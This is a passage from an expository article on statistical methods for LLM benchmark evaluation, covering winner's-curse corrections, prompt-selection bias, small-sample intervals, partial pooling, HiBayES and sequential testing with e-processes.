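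Even an adjustment below one point can matter for claims of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is loose because the 0.9-point adjustment is for the table of early 2026, which may have been more crowded than the tables those records topped. The old record was also inflated, so the difference between two records is probably less biased than either score.

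### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the correction, and the other half to score the same models again. At rank 1, the average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. At ranks 2 to 5, the correction removed about half of the gap. The uncorrected gap is larger than it would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

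The correction worked less well on the smallest benchmarks than those averages suggest. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which had 25 tasks in each half, the leader's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed 4.6. On Tau2 Airline, also with 25 tasks per half, the leader's score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9. Cells with ten trials are smaller still, and the theory behind the method is for large numbers of tasks, so fresh trials are a safer remedy for those cells.

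They also simulated benchmarks that resemble SWE-bench Verified, so that the true rates were known. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 after. A full-size bootstrap left an average excess of 0.46 points, and a simple form of partial pooling left 1.10. The typical error in the winner's score, which includes chance errors in both directions, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the systematic error but not the ordinary sampling noise.

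The adjustment is an average over all the models that might land at a given rank, so it doesn't show whether the current leader was luckier or less lucky than a typical winner. An adjusted score of 78.3% is a better guess on average, but it adds no evidence about the particular model.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true rates and clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues call an idealisation. The method tends to subtract too much when the leader is well ahead. In their simulation with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points although there was almost no bias to remove.

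The resample size is also a choice that theory doesn't settle. Xu and colleagues set its exponent to 0.9 before looking at the results, then tried values down to 0.4. The adjustment for rank 1 alone rose from 1.12 points to 1.91 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.18 to 1.23 on Tau2 Telecom. (The 0.90 reported for the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified is lower because it averages ranks 1 and 2.) The default gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks, so the published figures are at the cautious end of the range.

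The tiers also depend on how the analysis is done. Raising the level of the rank intervals from 80% to 99% expands SWE-bench Verified's leading tier from 13 entries to 29. Treating all tasks from one software project as a cluster cuts the tier to 4 and hardly changes the top adjustment. Xu and colleagues regard the clustered analysis as a stress test because there are only 12 projects. They also keep every model's answers fixed, so the intervals don't include variation between repeated runs.

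Larger benchmarks reduce the winner's expected excess, but slowly. By their estimate, a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to bring it down to one point, and about 2,500 for half a point.

### Choosing a prompt inside a cell

Selection can also happen before results are entered in the table. Suppose an evaluator tries five prompts on a model, runs ten trials with each, and reports only the best result. If the true rate is 30% with every prompt, the reported rate will average 47%. Another model with the same true rate, tested with a single fixed prompt, will average 30%. If all twenty models get the best of five prompts, the highest cell in the table is the best of 100 results and averages 68%.

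Developers increasingly leave this search to software that writes many prompts, scores them on benchmark items and refines the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a score after such a search might describe: how well the winning prompt did on the items used to choose it, and how well the whole procedure, searching and then using its result, would do on new items. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know the second.

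Their method, SIREN, begins after the search ends. It freezes the shortlist of surviving prompts and randomly splits a pool of items that the search never used into two halves. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and the result is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. SIREN repeats the split ten times and averages the results. Within each split, no item is used both to choose and to score a prompt. To get a confidence interval, the method randomly varies each item's weight and accounts for the item's effect on both the choice of prompt and the score.

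The weights come from a softmax, so each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(score / constant). Zhang and colleagues prefer this to picking the best prompt because a tiny change in the scores can change which prompt is picked when two are nearly tied. In their simulations, intervals meant to cover the target 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the single best prompt was picked near a tie, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with softmax weights.

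They tested the method on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They used eleven open-weight models, two prompt search methods and four search budgets, which makes 44 combinations of model and budget for each pairing of subject and search method. The reference was the softmax rule's average score over 100,000 random splits of the same data.

| Subject and search method | Best prompt's score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
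|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 points |

DSPy is a widely used program for optimising prompts. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each reported score correctly showed if the tuned system beat the default prompt. Reporting the best prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 of the 176 combinations, while SIREN did so in 167.

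Luck probably explains little of this gap. The main experiments set the constant in the softmax to 1, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. With two prompts that score 30% and 40%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist, and a prompt that really is better than the others will exceed it even without luck.

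A further check by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They used fresh data to compare the best prompt's score with that prompt's performance, and SIREN's score with the softmax rule's performance. The average errors were 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively, and both methods were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 combinations, so choosing and scoring on the same items did little harm in these tests.

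It is still good practice to choose a prompt on one set of trials and score it on another, and this matters far more for small cells than it did on MMLU-Pro. If five prompts are equally good and each gets ten trials, the highest score will be 17 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen prompt on ten fresh trials removes this bias. The approach that takes the least work is to choose each model's prompt on separate items before the battery begins, with the same search effort for every model.

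### Two effects that faded in a full corpus

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, reported his estimates at three successive sample sizes. A decompiler turns machine code back into source code. It can't recover the original variable names, so it invents ones like iVar1, where the prefix "i" marks a signed integer. Language models can replace these with descriptive names. Asjad wanted to know whether the models work the names out from the code or recall them from similar functions seen in training.

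He had a model rename the variables in each function, then repeat the task with parts of the information removed. One version shuffled the decompiler's invented names consistently, which destroyed the type prefixes but left the program's logic readable. Another replaced each occurrence of a name at random, which also destroyed the links between uses of the same variable. He measured how much closer the model's names were to the originals than the decompiler's names were, on a similarity scale whose useful range was only about 0.17 to 0.20 wide. He used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones that he wrote after finalizing his analysis plan.

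Before making any model calls, Asjad registered a plan that set five functions per group for this experiment. The plan required a p-value below 0.05 from a rank test whose lowest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625, so no result could have met the requirement. He then registered an extension to twelve functions per group, and later another to every function he had. Before the second extension, he committed to reporting a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one.

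Removing the type prefixes seemed to make the names worse in both groups. The estimates of what the prefixes contributed, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Stage | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 functions per group | +0.060 (0.007 to 0.132) | +0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |
| 12 functions per group | +0.054 (0.007 to 0.103) | +0.031 (0.005 to 0.056) |
| All functions (25 and 20) | −0.005 (−0.052 to 0.039) | +0.019 (−0.004 to 0.042) |

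The p-values were 0.021 and 0.034 with twelve functions, and 0.65 and 0.123 with all of them. Neither effect was a main comparison in the registered plan. They stood out among six comparisons, three for each group of functions, and neither would have remained significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

Because each stage includes the functions from the one before, the final averages still contain the data that made the effects look interesting. Subtracting the first twelve functions leaves only the fresh evidence, in which the 13 added textbook functions averaged about −0.06 and the eight added new functions averaged about zero. For the textbook functions, the change from +0.054 to −0.06 is larger than sampling noise should produce, judging by the intervals, even allowing for the choice among six comparisons. The first twelve may also have been a different kind of function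 from the rest.

Asjad lost the original outputs for the new functions in a file accident and reran that half of the study, so the figures for that group come from the second run. Both runs used identical inputs, but the estimate for the type prefixes, based on five functions, changed by 0.049 between them, which is as large as the effect it showed.

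## Estimating a cell from few trials

Ten trials can be enough to estimate a usable range for a cell's true rate, but not with the interval formula most people use. Results from the other cells in the battery are also evidence about that rate, so combining them with the ten trials can give a better single estimate than the observed share.

### Where the usual interval fails

Statisticians call the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the Wald interval. If a model has no successes in ten trials, the estimate is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/10) = 0. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes every success rate above zero, even though a model with a true rate of 20% would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time.

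Cells with a few successes have a milder form of the same problem. The formula uses the estimate in place of the true rate, so when a low rate comes out even lower by luck, the interval is again too narrow. In the running example, a model with 1 success in 10 gets an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes the true rate.

In the example, a cell has 0 or 1 success 15% of the time and 7 or more about 1% of the time. The interval misses the true rate of 30% in all those cases, so it contains the true rate only 84% of the time and misses it for about three of the twenty models. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low. If a success is an instance of harmful behaviour, even the top of such an interval understates how often the model behaves harmfully.

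### Three intervals for small cells

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the estimate. It includes every rate p for which the estimate p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 0 out of 10, squaring both sides gives p² ≤ 0.384 × p(1 − p), so p can be at most 0.384/1.384, or 28%. Solving the same inequality for any estimate gives the general formula, with z = 1.96:

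( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The middle of the 95% Wilson interval is (successes + 1.92)/(trials + 3.84), which is roughly the success rate after adding two successes and two failures. For a cell with no successes, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 28% after ten trials, 7% after fifty and 0.8% after 500.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. The upper end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, has a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the true rate at which a result as high or higher has a probability of 2.5%. For 0 out of 10, the upper end solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 31%. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate, but it is usually wider than it needs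 to be.

The third option is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the true rate is before the trials, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior after s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. The middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary 95% confidence interval this way.

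| Successes in 10 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

In the running example, the Wilson and beta intervals contain the true rate 92% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99%. Ten trials have only eleven possible results, so this coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, and no simple interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate.

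All four methods assume independent trials. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. A model that allowed for extra variation fitted the data markedly better on both benchmarks tested. If something affects many trials at once, such as a faulty tool during one run, even the Wilson interval will be too narrow.

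### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

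Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, the usual interval and the bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than their stated level, though the gap shrank as the number of questions grew. The Wilson and beta intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size, and Clopper-Pearson was too wide. The paper shows coverage in plots, but it can be calculated exactly for the usual 95% interval. Averaged over all true rates, it is 50% with three questions and 77% with ten.

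The beta interval had an advantage in this test because the simulated rates came from the uniform distribution used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rates clustered around the middle, near 83% or near 17%. The beta intervals were then too wide, because the uniform prior gave weight to rates that never occurred, but this problem shrank quickly with more data.

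The right coverage was harder to achieve when questions were clustered. With groups of five related questions, Miller's cluster correction did not restore it in small samples. Ten questions in two groups provide only two independent pieces of evidence about how much groups differ. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every size from 10 questions to 300.

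The usual interval for comparing two models was also much too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many values from each model's beta posterior and looking at the differences between them. This also gives the probability that one model is better. If one model gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 3 out of 10, uniform priors give a 90% probability that the first has the higher true rate.

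That 90% would be badly misleading in the running example, where the two rates are equal and someone might have picked the pair because of its large gap. Better intervals don't protect against the winner's curse. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 starts at 31%, which is already above the true rate. The highest cell has at least 6 successes in 62% of batteries, and in all of those its interval lies entirely above the true rate.

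### Choosing a method below 100 items

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared a much longer list of methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. The simulations used invented distributions, some deliberately awkward, and random subsets of real benchmark results. They covered pass/fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings on a five-point scale. Arawjo assessed each method's average coverage, interval width and worst coverage in any scenario, and built the recommendations into a free Python package, evalstats.

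For a single pass/fail rate, the package uses the Wilson interval, in agreement with Bowyer and colleagues. For two models tested on the same items, it uses an interval by Bonett and Price that depends only on the items where the models disagree. The method adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement, then applies the usual formula. Suppose two models are tested on the same fifty items, and the first alone succeeds on ten and the second alone on four. The adjusted shares are 11/52 and 5/52, so the estimated difference is 11.5 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to +26.

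Arawjo found that, for paired results, this simple interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The two papers partly measured different things, since Bowyer and colleagues reported average coverage over rates drawn from the prior that their method assumes. The evidence is also weaker for paired intervals than for single rates, with 300 simulated datasets per setting instead of 2,000. With 300 datasets, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

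The two papers agree about the bootstrap. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in almost every setting, and for paired pass/fail results no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. One smoothed version worked well on continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew.

When an evaluator compares many models, evalstats uses the Šidák method to widen every interval so that all of them are correct at the same time in 95% of cases. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the confidence level for each interval rises to 0.95 to the power 1/190, or 99.97%, and the standard error multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.64. Under the ordinary formula, if two independent cells have true rates near 30% and ten trials each, their observed rates would have to differ by about 75 points for the interval to exclude zero. With fifty trials each, the required gap is about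 33 points.

The package reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would leave every cell in a ten-trial table blank. Arawjo describes this limit as only loosely based on the simulations. A Wilson interval from 11% to 60% is correct for 3 successes in 10 independent trials, and printing it warns readers more clearly than leaving the cell blank. The limit makes more sense for comparisons and significance tests, where small samples cause more trouble.

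Scores from a model judge need a further correction for the judge's errors, which evalstats makes using prediction-powered inference. Humans label a random sample of the judged items, and evalstats uses those labels to estimate the judge's average error and correct the result. This requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items, so a cell in the running example would qualify only after its last trial.

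### Borrowing from the other cells

A uniform prior treats a true rate of 95% as just as plausible as one of 30%. In a battery, evaluators also have the results from other cells. If nineteen models score around 30%, the twentieth probably doesn't have a true rate of 95%, and ten trials on that model aren't enough to justify ignoring the other results. Partial pooling estimates each cell from its own data and from the other cells, giving the other cells more weight when a cell has few trials of its own.

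The simplest version for pass/fail trials is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the models' true rates come from a shared beta distribution with mean μ, and uses that distribution as the prior for every cell. The strength of the prior is a number K, measured in trials. For a cell with s successes in n trials, the pooled estimate is

(s + K × μ) / (n + K)

A prior worth ten trials at 30% adds three imaginary successes and seven imaginary failures to each cell. A model with 6 successes out of 10 then has a pooled estimate of 9/20, or 45%, with a credible interval from about 24% to 66%. For a model with 0 out of 10, the estimate rises to 15%, with an interval from 3% to 33%.

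The same formula is a weighted average in which the cell's own estimate has weight n/(n + K). With K = 10, the weight rises with the number of trials:

| Trials in the cell | Weight on its own data | Pooled estimate if 60% succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 45% |
| 20 | 67% | 50% |
| 50 | 83% | 55% |
| 100 | 91% | 57% |
| 500 | 98% | 59% |

If every cell has the same number of trials, pooling narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their ranking. Pooling can reverse the ranking when the number of trials differs. For example, a model with 27 successes in 50 trials (54%) has a lower observed rate than one with 6 in 10 (60%), but its pooled estimate is higher, at 50% compared with 45%.

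Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average when the prior matches the actual spread of true rates. The average squared error is then n/(n + K) times that of the direct estimates, which is also the weight each direct estimate receives. With K = 10 and ten trials per cell, pooling halves the average squared error and reduces the typical error from about 14 points to 10. With fifty trials per cell, it reduces the average squared error by only a sixth.

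If the prior is correct, the pooled estimate also doesn't overstate cells picked for being extreme. Cells with 6 successes in 10 then have an average true rate of 45%, the same as the pooled estimate. This holds even if someone picks one of those cells because its 6 was the highest in the table, since the choice depends only on results that the calculation already uses.

In the running example, the prior is only partly right. The highest of twenty cells averages 58% after ten trials, and a prior worth ten trials lowers that to 44%, which cuts the excess over the true rate from 28 points to 14. The rest remains because the prior is set for true rates that differ by about 14 points, when they are all equal. The credible intervals are more reliable. They exclude the true rate only for cells with 8 or more successes, so the top cell's interval misses it in 3% of batteries, compared with 62% for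 the Wilson interval.

Partial pooling helps large leaderboards much less. It removed little of the winner's excess in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, probably because, with 500 tasks and widely differing entries, the method puts nearly all the weight on each entry's own data. Pulling every entry slightly towards the overall average does little to correct for luck among a dozen nearly equal entries at the top.

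### Estimating the spread between models

Evaluators can usually estimate μ and K from the battery itself. The average of the cells gives μ. K depends on how much the models' true rates differ, because a beta distribution with mean μ and strength K has variance μ(1 − μ)/(K + 1). The more similar the true rates are, the larger K is and the more strongly the estimates are pulled toward μ.

The observed estimates vary for two reasons: the true rates differ, and each estimate has sampling noise. Evaluators can calculate how much noise to expect and treat the rest as real. If R is the observed variance divided by μ(1 − μ)/n, the variance that equal models would show by chance, then

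K + 1 = (n − 1) / (R − 1)

Suppose twenty models average 30% over ten trials each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed variance is 0.040, and it would be about 0.021 if all the models had the same true rate, so R is 1.9. The formula then gives a K of about 9. The true rates therefore have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points, and the estimate for a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 trials falls from 60% to 46%. If the observed standard deviation is 14.5 points or less, chance alone can explain all of it, so K is infinite and the estimate for every cell is the overall average.

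Twenty small cells give only a rough estimate of the spread in true rates. When all the true rates are equal, as in the running example, the method correctly finds no spread in about half of batteries. In about one in twenty, chance alone produces an estimated standard deviation of 12 points or more.

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) used it to estimate a model's performance on many small subgroups of data, and cites earlier uses such as estimating incomes in small places from census data. The resulting intervals were consistently narrower than those based on each subgroup alone and still had close to the stated coverage. For large subgroups, the pooled and direct estimates agreed.

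The same statistical model can pool the tasks in one cell instead of the models in a battery. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used it to estimate how often a language model would succeed at a task many times in a row. Direct estimates from a few trials are unreliable for this. A language model with a 90% chance of success on a task passes five out of five trials 59% of the time, and the direct estimate then puts its chance of sixty successes in a row at 100%, when the true chance is 0.2%.

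Tironi and colleagues used five trials per task to estimate how success rates vary across tasks. They then predicted the chance of succeeding in all of sixty attempts and the chance of succeeding in at least one, and compared these predictions with results from 80 trials. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions, pooling data across tasks reduced the error, averaged over the two measures, from about 13–15 points to 1.4–6.6 points.

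Pooling lost its advantage when the evaluator had enough trials to measure the target directly. With ten trials per task and a target of ten attempts or fewer, standard unbiased estimates were more accurate than pooling in every comparison. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend pooling for predictions beyond the observed number of trials and for intervals. Those intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide on a competition with 30 problems and five trials each, because results on so few problems are weak evidence about other problems.

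### HiBayES

HiBayES, software by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, extends partial pooling to batteries with several levels, such as items within tests, tests within subject areas, and several models taking all of them. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a rate below 0 or above 1. Each cell's log-odds are the overall average plus adjustments for the model, the subject area and the test. The software estimates the typical size of each kind of adjustment from the data.

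HiBayES is a fully Bayesian method, so the average and the spread have priors too. Empirical Bayes calculates one value of K and then treats it as known, which makes its intervals somewhat too narrow unless it corrects for this. HiBayES draws thousands of plausible combinations of all the unknown quantities, so its intervals include the uncertainty about the spread.

The first two published tests of HiBayES used a lot of data. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all items together gives about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning items. HiBayES's overall estimate is midway between the two area scores, and an evaluator could get much the same result by averaging those scores.

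The second test compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both showed clear differences on two of them, a coding benchmark and a set of yes/no questions.

Luettgau and colleagues note that the standard errors in these tests were narrower than the HiBayES intervals. The comparison is uneven because one standard error on each side covers only about 68%. The usual 95% intervals for the first test are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as those from HiBayES. With thousands of items, pooling can improve the estimates only a little, so these tests demonstrate the software but don't show that it helps with small cells.

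The third test is closer to that situation. It ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tool-use tasks for agents, with ten repeats per task and different amounts of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1, so the software gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper that uses HiBayES, compared this kind of statistical model with three simpler methods on an agentic benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the statistical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters.

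This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps them steady even when the prior is wrong. The published settings show how much the prior can matter. In the second test, the prior for the spread between models had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. Near a rate of 30%, this means that models typically differ by 2 points, and the prior carries as much weight as nearly 500 trials. A model that succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials would get an estimate of 31%. The third test used a scale of 0.5, which corresponds to a spread of about 10 points and would give the same model an estimate of 41%.

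These priors apply to the spread, so the data can still raise its estimate. Thousands of items easily do this, but twenty cells with ten trials each raise it much less. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, to check that they look plausible. An evaluator who ran this check with settings copied from the second test would find that all the simulated models were nearly the same.

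One of their rules for reading intervals is also unsafe in small cells. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A cell with 3 successes in 10 trials has an interval from 11% to 61%, which contains the interval for a model with 250 successes in 500 trials (46% to 54%). By this rule the two models would be equivalent, even though the first has too little data to show a difference.

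### When one model really is different

The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide an unusual model. Suppose nineteen models in the running example have a true rate of 30% and the twentieth has a true rate of 80%. After ten trials, the unusual model typically has 8 successes. Estimating the spread then typically gives an average of 32.5% and a K of about 16, so the model's pooled estimate is only 50%. Its credible interval of about 32% to 69% excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval for 8 out of 10, 49% to 94%, includes it.

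Pooling still makes the battery as a whole more accurate. With the prior fixed at those typical values, the typical errors are:

| Cells | Direct estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The nineteen ordinary models | 14.5 points | 5.7 points |
| The unusual model | 12.6 points | 30 points |
| All twenty | 14.4 points | 8.7 points |

This trade-off is good for someone who wants to know how common a behaviour is among models, or who wants to avoid following up scores that were high only by chance. It would be a poor choice for a safety test intended to find the one model that behaves badly if the evaluator looked only at the pooled estimates.

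The error shrinks as the model gets more trials. If only the unusual model runs 40 more trials and ends with 40 successes in 50, a prior worth 16 trials at 32.5% gives it a pooled estimate of about 68%.

Printing the direct estimates and their intervals next to the pooled ones is the easiest way to notice such a model. A change from 80% to 50% is large enough for a reader to see the prior's effect. The evaluator can then refit the prior without the suspicious cell and calculate how unlikely that cell's result would be under the new fit. If the other nineteen cells show only chance variation around 30%, a given cell has a 0.16% chance of 8 or more successes, and at least one of twenty equal cells would score that high in 3% of batteries.

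Leaving the cell out matters because an outlier inflates the estimated spread, which makes the outlier look less unusual. Under the prior fitted to all twenty cells, about a quarter of batteries would contain a score of 8 or more, so a check against that prior would not flag the cell.

Trying other priors shows how much the conclusion depends on them. With the prior average fixed at 30%, a result of 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 63% if the prior counts as much as five trials, 55% if it counts as much as ten and 47% if it counts as much as twenty. If a decision depends on whether the rate is above 50%, these data can't settle it. A prior with heavier tails, which allows for occasional extreme models, pulls outliers less strongly toward the average. Tironi and colleagues allow for separate groups of tasks by combining up to four beta distributions, but twenty small cells are rarely enough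 to distinguish such groups.

The estimate also depends on which models the evaluator pools. Suppose fifteen models from one developer have true rates of 20% and five from another have true rates of 60%. Pooling all twenty gives an average of 30% and a K of about 6, so a model from the second developer with 6 out of 10 gets an estimate of 49%. Pooling within each developer would leave the estimate at about 60%. HiBayES can include such groups as an extra level, and Luettgau and colleagues mention developers and model families as natural groups.

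Small groups give imprecise estimates. The average of five cells with ten trials each has a standard error of about 7 points, and five cells are too few to estimate the spread within the group well. Trying several groupings and keeping the one with the most striking result also reintroduces selection bias, so it is safer to define the groups before seeing any scores.

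## Looking at results before the battery is complete

Evaluators can usually see results while a battery is running. Whether looking causes harm depends on what they do next. They can carry on as planned, or they can stop a cell or add trials to it because of its result.

Looking at interim results doesn't change the final estimates if every cell still gets its planned fifty trials, whatever those results are. It can also reveal a broken grader or a tool that keeps crashing.

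### Stopping or extending a cell because of its result

Suppose an evaluator in the running example stops any cell that has six or more successes after ten trials, because the result already seems clear. If the true rate is 30%, 4.7% of cells stop early, and 62% of batteries contain at least one such cell. The average estimate for the stopped cells is 63%. Forty more trials would have removed most of this overestimate, bringing the average down to 37%.

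The rule distorts the overall rate much less. The average of the twenty percentages is about 31%, slightly too high. Dividing all successes by all trials gives almost exactly 30%, because a stopped cell contributes only ten trials to the total.

Adding trials because of a result can bias the table in the other direction. Suppose every cell has a true rate of harmful behaviour of 30%. A developer plans ten trials per cell, then adds forty to every cell with four or more harmful responses, hoping that the bad results were flukes. About 35% of cells get the extra trials, and their average falls from 46% to 33%. The other cells stay at an average of 21%. The average of the whole table is 25.5%, even though the developer counted every trial, because only the cells with high results got extra trials that could bring them closer to the true rate.

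### Repeated significance tests

Evaluators may also stop when a result becomes statistically significant. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if they run it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each time they repeat the test as the data grow, they add another chance of a false positive.

In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), the medical statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often repeated tests on binomial, normal and exponential data produce a significant result when there is no real effect. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a blog post, repeated the binomial part with 10,000 simulations and matched nearly all of their exact values to the first significant figure.

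McPherson's short article for doctors, *Statistics* (1974), gave an example with ten tests on accumulating data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the repeated testing raised the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and lowering the threshold for each test to 1.07% brought it back to 5%. For equally spaced tests on normal data, the rate is 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. The rate keeps rising with more tests because the difference needed for significance shrinks as data accumulate. Someone who never stopped testing would eventually get a significant result even with no real effect.

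In the running example, an evaluator might test whether each model differs from 30% after every ten trials, five times in all. By the normal approximation, the chance that at least one of the twenty models gives a false positive is then 95%, compared with 64% if the evaluator tests each model only once, at the end.

An evaluator who knows the number of looks in advance can correct for them. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6% per test keeps the overall false-positive rate for one cell at 5%. At fifty trials, this threshold widens the interval from ±12.7 points to ±15.6. McPherson advised fixing the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol.

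Evaluations of language models often don't follow such a schedule. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read price charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop runs early when the budget runs out, when a provider withdraws a model, or when they decide to after seeing interim results.

### Confidence sequences and e-processes

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of trials. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. An evaluator can therefore check after each trial and stop at any point based on the results so far. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% interval has the stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

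Confidence sequences date from the 1960s. Many recent ones use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) traces the modern theory to Vovk and Wang and to Grünwald and colleagues.

An e-process can be pictured as the capital of a gambler who bets against a candidate true rate p, starting with 1. Before each trial, the gambler uses the earlier results to make a guess g at the true rate. The trial then multiplies the capital by

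g/p after a success, or (1 − g)/(1 − p) after a failure

If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is p × g/p + (1 − p) × (1 − g)/(1 − p) = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If p is wrong and the guesses are reasonably good, the capital tends to grow.

A simple guess is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), which starts at one half. When the candidate is 30%, a success on the first trial multiplies the capital by 1.67 and a failure multiplies it by 0.71. After ten trials, the capital is 0.34 with three successes, 2.5 with six, 10 with seven and 63 with eight, and only 63 is high enough to reject 30%.

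The evaluator repeats this calculation for every candidate rate and keeps those whose capital has stayed below 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, so the rates that remain form a 95% confidence sequence. The intervals below use only the capital at the sample size shown:

| Observed result | Wilson interval, fixed sample | Interval from the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 4% to 73% |
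| 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% | 13% to 52% |
| 150 of 500 | 26% to 34% | 23% to 37% |

E-process intervals are wider because the 5% error allowance has to cover every possible stopping point, while a fixed-sample interval can use all of it at one sample size. With 6 successes out of 10, the e-process interval runs from 19% to 92% and, unlike the Wilson interval, includes the true rate of 30%.

This protection applies to one cell at a time. To have at least a 95% chance that the sequences for all twenty models are right, the evaluator can raise the threshold from 20 to 400.

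The bets are fair only if earlier results don't change the chance of success on the next trial. Results within an episode are related, so *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bases its sequential evidence on the average score of whole episodes.

### What sequential evaluation saves

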